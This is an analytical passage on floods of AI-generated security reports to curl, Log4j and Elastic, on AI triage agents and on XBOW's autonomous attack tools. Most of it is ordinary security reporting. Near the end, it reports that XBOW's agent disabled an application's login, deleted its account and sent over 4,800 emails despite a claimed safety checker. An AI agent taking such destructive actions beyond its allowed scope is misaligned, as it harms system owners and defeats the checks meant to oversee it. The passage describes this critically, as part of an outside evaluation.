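The reports that curl could identify as AI slop were too few to explain the drop in the confirmed rate. Of the 32 reports curl had received by early May 2025, two were genuine vulnerabilities, ten were ordinary bugs and six were AI slop, according to *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*. Without the six, the confirmed rate would have been 2 in 26, or about 8%, still only half the earlier level. In the July figures, about 20% of reports were slop and 5% were genuine, so removing the slop raises the rate only to about 6%.

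Undetected slop could make up the difference. About two-thirds of all reports would have to be slop to bring a 5% rate back to 15%. In slides from February 2026, Stenberg put the share at 30 to 70% and said the exact rate was hard to assess. At 30%, the rate for the remaining reports would be about 7%, and at 70% it would be about 17%. So AI could explain nearly all of the fall or only a small part of it.

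HackerOne found, in a comparison it made for Stenberg, that curl's report volume had risen sharply while other open-source bounty programs, such as those of Ruby, Node and Rails, received about as many reports as before or slightly fewer. People reporting flaws in those projects had access to the same chatbots, so AI alone can't explain why curl fared worse. Stenberg suspected that bounty money was a large part of the reason, but the other programs offered bounties too, and he acknowledged that the exact cause was unknown.

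HackerOne's later account also suggests that curl was unusual. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, calls January 2026 the "human-only submission era" on the platform and says the AI-driven volume began in February. The label can't be literally true, since curl had already received AI reports and XBOW had submitted them, but it makes a general surge before February unlikely.

Ending the payments was a poor test of Stenberg's suspicion, because curl moved its security reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. On 4 February he said that early data suggested the change might not make much difference. *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* reported that submissions had fallen and that slop had already reached the new inbox, but Stenberg couldn't tell whether the drop would last or was just a result of the move. Someone at his talk said their project had never offered a bounty but had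 still received 600% more such reports. Curl went back to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards, and the quality of its reports soon rose, so later figures can't isolate the effect of the money either.

### Replies from the platforms, and Log4j's experience

HackerOne's Michiel Prins told The Stack that programs could reduce AI-generated reports without ending their bounties. He conceded that the available measures may be harder to use for open-source projects, which have limited resources and want to remain open to everyone.

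In an opinion piece published by Bugcrowd, the hacker AMR (2026) blamed lazy people rather than AI and wrote that platforms were responsible for filtering out bad reports. Stenberg had said much the same about people and had asked HackerOne for better tools. AMR cited Rogers as an example of good practice, but overstated the case by saying that Rogers sent only validated issues. Curl made about 50 fixes from Rogers's first list of more than 200 issues, and the rest included some false positives.

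AMR predicted that programs would demand proofs that are hard to fake, examine new accounts more closely and perhaps take deposits. Curl's experience shows the limits of each measure. The HTTP/3 report included a detailed proof, so requiring proof helps only if someone other than the project's volunteers checks it. The account that reported the false buffer overflow already had a decent reputation. Deposits would raise the same problems as the fee Stenberg had rejected.

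Apache Log4j, a widely used tool for recording what software does, had similar trouble on another platform, YesWeHack. Its bounty began in 2024 with outside funding, according to Apache Log4j's *Log4j participates in the bug bounty program* (2024). In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, a maintainer, ppkarwasz (2026), counted 32 reports from July 2024 to November 2025, which led to three published vulnerabilities. Another 50 arrived in the next three months, about nine times the earlier monthly rate. The maintainer judged the recent reports overwhelmingly AI-generated and thought that perhaps one in twenty described a real problem, even a minor one. The surge began in December, before curl announced its closure, so people leaving curl's program can't have started it.

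In response, Log4j's maintainers decided to sort reports quickly into serious and questionable ones, and the questionable ones might wait weeks or months. Ppkarwasz planned to spend no more than a fifth of the time available for Log4j on the AI-generated reports.

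## Accurate AI reports and overloaded programs, March to December 2026

Curl went back to HackerOne in March 2026 because GitHub's system for receiving reports had not been good enough. The reports were different from then on, and in April Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that AI slop was no longer a problem. The team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, the same as before AI or slightly better, and more of the rest than before described ordinary bugs. Stenberg could tell from the reports' wording that nearly all reporters now used AI.

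curl also received about twice as many reports as in 2025. By late May more than one was arriving every day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's *curl up 2026 summary*. Fewer than 5% of reports were confirmed in 2025, so twice as many reports with three times the confirmation rate meant roughly six times as many real vulnerabilities. At a 15% confirmation rate, one report a day yields about one vulnerability a week, which fits Stenberg's April forecast of close to 50 for the year. In May he raised it to at least 60.

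People were sending curl good reports without being paid. In *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, Stenberg mentioned that no reporter had questioned the lack of a reward, and that curl's security contact file now stated that there was no bounty.

Accurate reports take more work than false ones. The team can close a false report after disproving it. For a real vulnerability, someone has to verify the claim, judge how serious it is, write a fix, work out which release introduced the mistake, write a public advisory and discuss all of it with the reporter. Stenberg said in his October slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that this takes hours to days per issue and that the fix is usually the quick part. Several people often run the same tools, so the team also gets detailed duplicates. In May Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on security reports, and said he might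 soon have to cut his hours.

Curl was no longer unusual. People from more than 25 other projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Python, said in what Stenberg called an unscientific poll that they had seen the same change. People from Ruby said so too, although its bounty program had seen no such rise when HackerOne compared projects for Stenberg in the winter.

In October Stenberg said slop was "practically gone" and the harder problem was now the number of good reports. That month curl released version 8.23.0 a few weeks early because one report had revealed "a rather significant flaw". The release also fixed 21 other vulnerabilities, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026).

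### Real defects that are not vulnerabilities

"Good" can mean two things here, and a case from November 2026 separates them. OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that looks for flaws in open-source software, had produced 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl. Stenberg published the team's verdicts:

| Curl's verdict | Claims | Share of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
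| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner found a real defect in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but the defect was a vulnerability, as the scanner claimed, in only 11% of the 45.

Whether a defect is an ordinary bug or a vulnerability usually depends on what an attacker could do with it. Suppose a program crashes when it receives a badly formed address. If only the person running the program can supply that address, they can crash only their own program, so the defect is a bug. If a hostile server can supply it, the server can crash other people's programs, so the defect is a vulnerability. The code may look identical in both cases, so a reviewer has to know how people use the software and what its documentation promises.

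An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model had gone wrong in the same way. Anthropic had withheld Mythos from the public in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. Someone with access ran it on curl, and the resulting report in May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, Stenberg and his colleagues accepted one, of low severity. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were shortcomings that curl's documentation already mentions.

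The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities doesn't show how much the reports have improved. Up to January 2024, 66% of the reports curl received were neither vulnerabilities nor ordinary bugs. Only 9% of the scanner's batch was neither, although its share of vulnerabilities was slightly lower. The comparison is loose because the first set came from many people over several years and the second from a single service. Fixing the 36 ordinary bugs improves curl, but the project also had to establish that each one was not a danger to users, which is harder than noticing that a report describes a function that doesn't exist.

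Some of the findings matter. The same service found CVE-2026-92392, which is rated high severity. That is rare for curl. As of late May, its most recent high-severity flaw dated from October 2023. Aisle, the company whose researcher had sent curl lists of possible problems in 2025, is now credited with 35 CVEs. SecurityWeek quoted Aisle as saying that the easy curl bugs are long gone and the rest are in places such as old protocol code and the selection of login credentials.

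Stenberg had concluded from the Mythos scan that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing". He also said that earlier AI tools had removed many of the easier bugs, so a low count was to be expected. The high-severity finding is another reason not to read much into that one scan.

### Handling reports in public

On 26 October curl began handling low- and medium-severity security reports in public. Previously, it had kept every security report private until a fix was ready. Nearly all of curl's vulnerabilities are of low or medium severity.

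Public reports should save effort, because anyone can help with them and a second person who finds the same flaw can see that it is already known. Secrecy also protects users less than it used to, because attackers can run the same tools and find the same flaws, as Stenberg had warned in April.

But an attacker who reads a public report doesn't have to run the tools. The flaw stays open until curl publishes a fix, and for much longer in televisions, cars and other devices that get updates slowly. The rule also relies on someone judging the severity correctly at the start. If a flaw looks minor but turns out to be serious, or if an attacker can combine it with another flaw, the details are already public and curl can't withdraw them.

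### What triage costs

Stenberg's team doesn't record its hours, but Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software and runs a paid program on HackerOne, has published figures that allow an estimate. According to Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* (2026), the program used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, and a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical one. That comes to 300 to 850 hours a year, or roughly two to five months of one person's full-time work.

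In the first half of 2026, Elastic received over 1,390 reports, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. At the same rate of 30 to 60 minutes each, they would take about 700 to 1,390 hours. One person works perhaps 900 hours in six months, so a job that had taken part of one engineer's time could now take more than one engineer working full time.

Elastic found that its share of useful reports was falling, while curl's was rising. Elastic's analysts spent most of their time on reports that they closed as informative or not applicable. Bounties may explain part of the difference, since Elastic pays them and curl doesn't. The products also differ. Many of Elastic's features make network requests or show information by design, and these can look like flaws to someone who doesn't know the product. Experiences varied even within Elastic, whose Python client was one of the projects that told Stenberg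 they had seen the same improvement as curl.

Finding possible flaws now costs far less than checking them. Stenberg's slides quote an example from the security vendor Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about 9 cents per finding. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

### Changes at the programs, and AI triage

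Several programs changed their terms during the year. The Internet Bug Bounty, which pays people for finding flaws in open-source software, lowered its payouts and paused. GitHub restructured its program in July, and Google reportedly froze its open-source program in October. HackerOne's conduct rules cover the misuse of AI.

Elastic instead gave the initial triage to AI. HackerOne's own AI filters the reports first. Those that pass go to an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, which works through eight stages. It summarizes the claim, checks whether the behavior is a flaw or a feature, identifies who the attacker would be, and checks whether that person already has the same access legitimately. It then scores the severity and recommends what to do. A separate review scores the report without access to the agent's answer, then compares the two. If the agent recommends testing the flaw, the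 system tries to reproduce it on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes. A typical report costs about $2 to process, and a person still makes the final decision on every report.

In a test on 764 old reports, the agent agreed with Elastic's engineers 85% of the time. Most reports are bad, so even a crude system would often agree with them. The agent rejects about 70% of reports after its analysis, and if the engineers had rejected the same share, a program that rejected everything would have agreed with them 70% of the time. Elastic also wrote the agent's rules while studying its whole archive of about 3,300 reports, so if the 764 came from that archive, the score probably somewhat overstates the agent's accuracy on new reports. Elastic says accuracy on new reports is what counts, but it had not yet published that figure. The engineers' decisions are also an imperfect standard,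 as *From Reviewers' Lens* found when it compared near-identical reports.

Wrongly rejecting a report is also much worse than wrongly accepting one, because it may leave a real flaw in the product rather than just take up some of an engineer's time. Even after five rounds of tuning, about a third of the reports that the agent accepted in a sample of 300 were ones that people had rejected. Elastic gives no figure for real flaws rejected, but says the agent was too skeptical about cross-site scripting, the type of flaw that made up much of XBOW's work in 2025. Elastic then adjusted the rules.

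Elastic's main safeguard is the engineer who reads the agent's analysis before deciding, so it depends on how carefully the engineer reads. Elastic found that both people and AI tend to adopt the framing of whatever they read first, and early versions of its agent repeated the reporter's wording unchecked in over 30% of analyses. An engineer who starts from a confident recommendation to reject could be misled in the same way. Elastic writes that the 15% of reports outside the agreement rate go straight to people, but the system can only pass on cases where it detects a problem, which excludes those where it is confidently wrong.

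### What people still do better

Kara Sprague, HackerOne's chief executive, said in an interview with Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*, that AI is good at finding familiar types of flaw in large numbers but less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business works. Her examples were abusing a refund process, skipping an approval step, and combining several harmless-looking behaviors to take over an account. She thought people were also better at judging what a flaw means for the affected organisation, and would not say how long either advantage would last.

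HackerOne makes money by connecting companies with human researchers, so it has an interest in this being true. Some of its evidence is also weak. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of researchers named business-logic flaws as their fastest-growing category, which shows where people are looking but not whether AI could find the same flaws. The OSS Scanner case better supports Sprague's point about judgement, because curl's maintainers had to decide which of the 41 real defects mattered.

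Sprague conceded that routine findings will earn less as automated tools make them easier to find. But HackerOne's total payments to researchers were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, so the cuts at some programs were not part of a general fall in spending.

### XBOW's claims in 2026, and an outside test

XBOW made larger claims in 2026 than it had the year before. Ziegler (2026), in *We Ran 1,060 Autonomous Attacks*, wrote that its agents had submitted "over 1,060 vulnerabilities" on HackerOne with "zero false positives". The 1,060 figure is the June 2025 count of reports, of which programs had then accepted 433. The claim of zero false positives is stronger than de Moor's earlier range of 0 to 10%. Ziegler, who works at XBOW, also wrote that people reviewed the reports for compliance and took no part in finding or exploiting the flaws. Ziegler didn't say how many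 findings the reviewers rejected, which a commenter had asked in 2025.

More complex attacks have greatly weakened the complaint that XBOW finds only easy flaws. Ziegler describes a 48-step attack that began with a low-severity flaw that let XBOW make a server send requests, but not see the replies. XBOW built image files that made the server's software read a private file and encode its contents as pixel colors, then recovered the file byte by byte. XBOW has since announced a chain of Chrome exploits, built in six days, that lets an attacker take over a Windows computer remotely. Its website also lists three critical CVEs and a place on Microsoft's leaderboard for security researchers.

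For validation and severity there is an outside test. Carettoni and Trummer, in *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, ran XBOW and a competing product from Aikido on two open-source web applications in March and April 2026. The applications were Fider, which collects feedback from users, and Photoview, a photo gallery, and the testers drew them at random from a list of 442. Aikido paid for the study, but the authors' firm, Doyensec, kept control of the method and results. They checked every finding by hand:

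| | XBOW | Aikido |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported | 32 | 51 |
| Real | 31 (97%) | 49 (96%) |
| Severity correct, among the real ones | 21 (68%) | 34 (69%) |

One of XBOW's 32 findings was false, which is well within de Moor's range. XBOW was less accurate about severity. It misjudged the severity of ten real findings, rating nine too high and one too low. Most of the nine were flaws that had little or no practical effect or that only an administrator could exploit. Aikido's product did no better, so the problem isn't specific to XBOW. The test covered only two applications and supplied the source code, so it can't establish how accurate XBOW's reports on HackerOne were.

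It does give some idea of how long XBOW's reports take to check. A Doyensec researcher needed about seven hours to check the Fider findings, or less than 20 minutes each, compared with Elastic's 30 to 60 minutes for a typical report. This supports Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 argument that a working exploit saves the reviewer time, although the researcher also had the source code and a running copy of the application. Some of the time was saved because seven of the vulnerabilities shared a single cause, which adds to the doubt about how many separate flaws lay behind XBOW's 2025 total.

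It remained unclear whether XBOW relied on human help. XBOW delivered the Fider report five days after the scan ended, and the report gave inconsistent totals for its findings. Carettoni and Trummer could not tell whether software had miscounted or someone had edited the document. During the scan, XBOW disabled the application's login method, deleted the account it was using and made the application send over 4,800 emails, although Ziegler had written a month earlier that a safety checker approves every action before XBOW takes it.

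At the time of the test, XBOW could use only one account per scan, which seriously limited its ability to find access flaws like the one in the shop's order page. In May, Muñoz (2026) described in *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”* how XBOW had since added multiple accounts and a new way of checking such flaws. At first, a language model had listed arguments for and against each suspected flaw and then decided, but it had no information about how the application was supposed to behave. Now agents first log in under different roles, such as manager and ordinary user, browse without attacking anything, and record what each role can and can't do. If another agent later finds, for example, that a user can open someone else's invoice, the validator compares this with the record.

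Muñoz acknowledges that no deterministic check can confirm these flaws, so Ziegler's statement that deterministic logic decides what is real doesn't apply to them. The agents also learn the rules by watching the application, so if it openly shows every user everyone's invoices, they may record that as normal and miss the flaw. Muñoz reports that false positives fell significantly but gives no error rates, and Carettoni and Trummer ran their test too early to measure the change.
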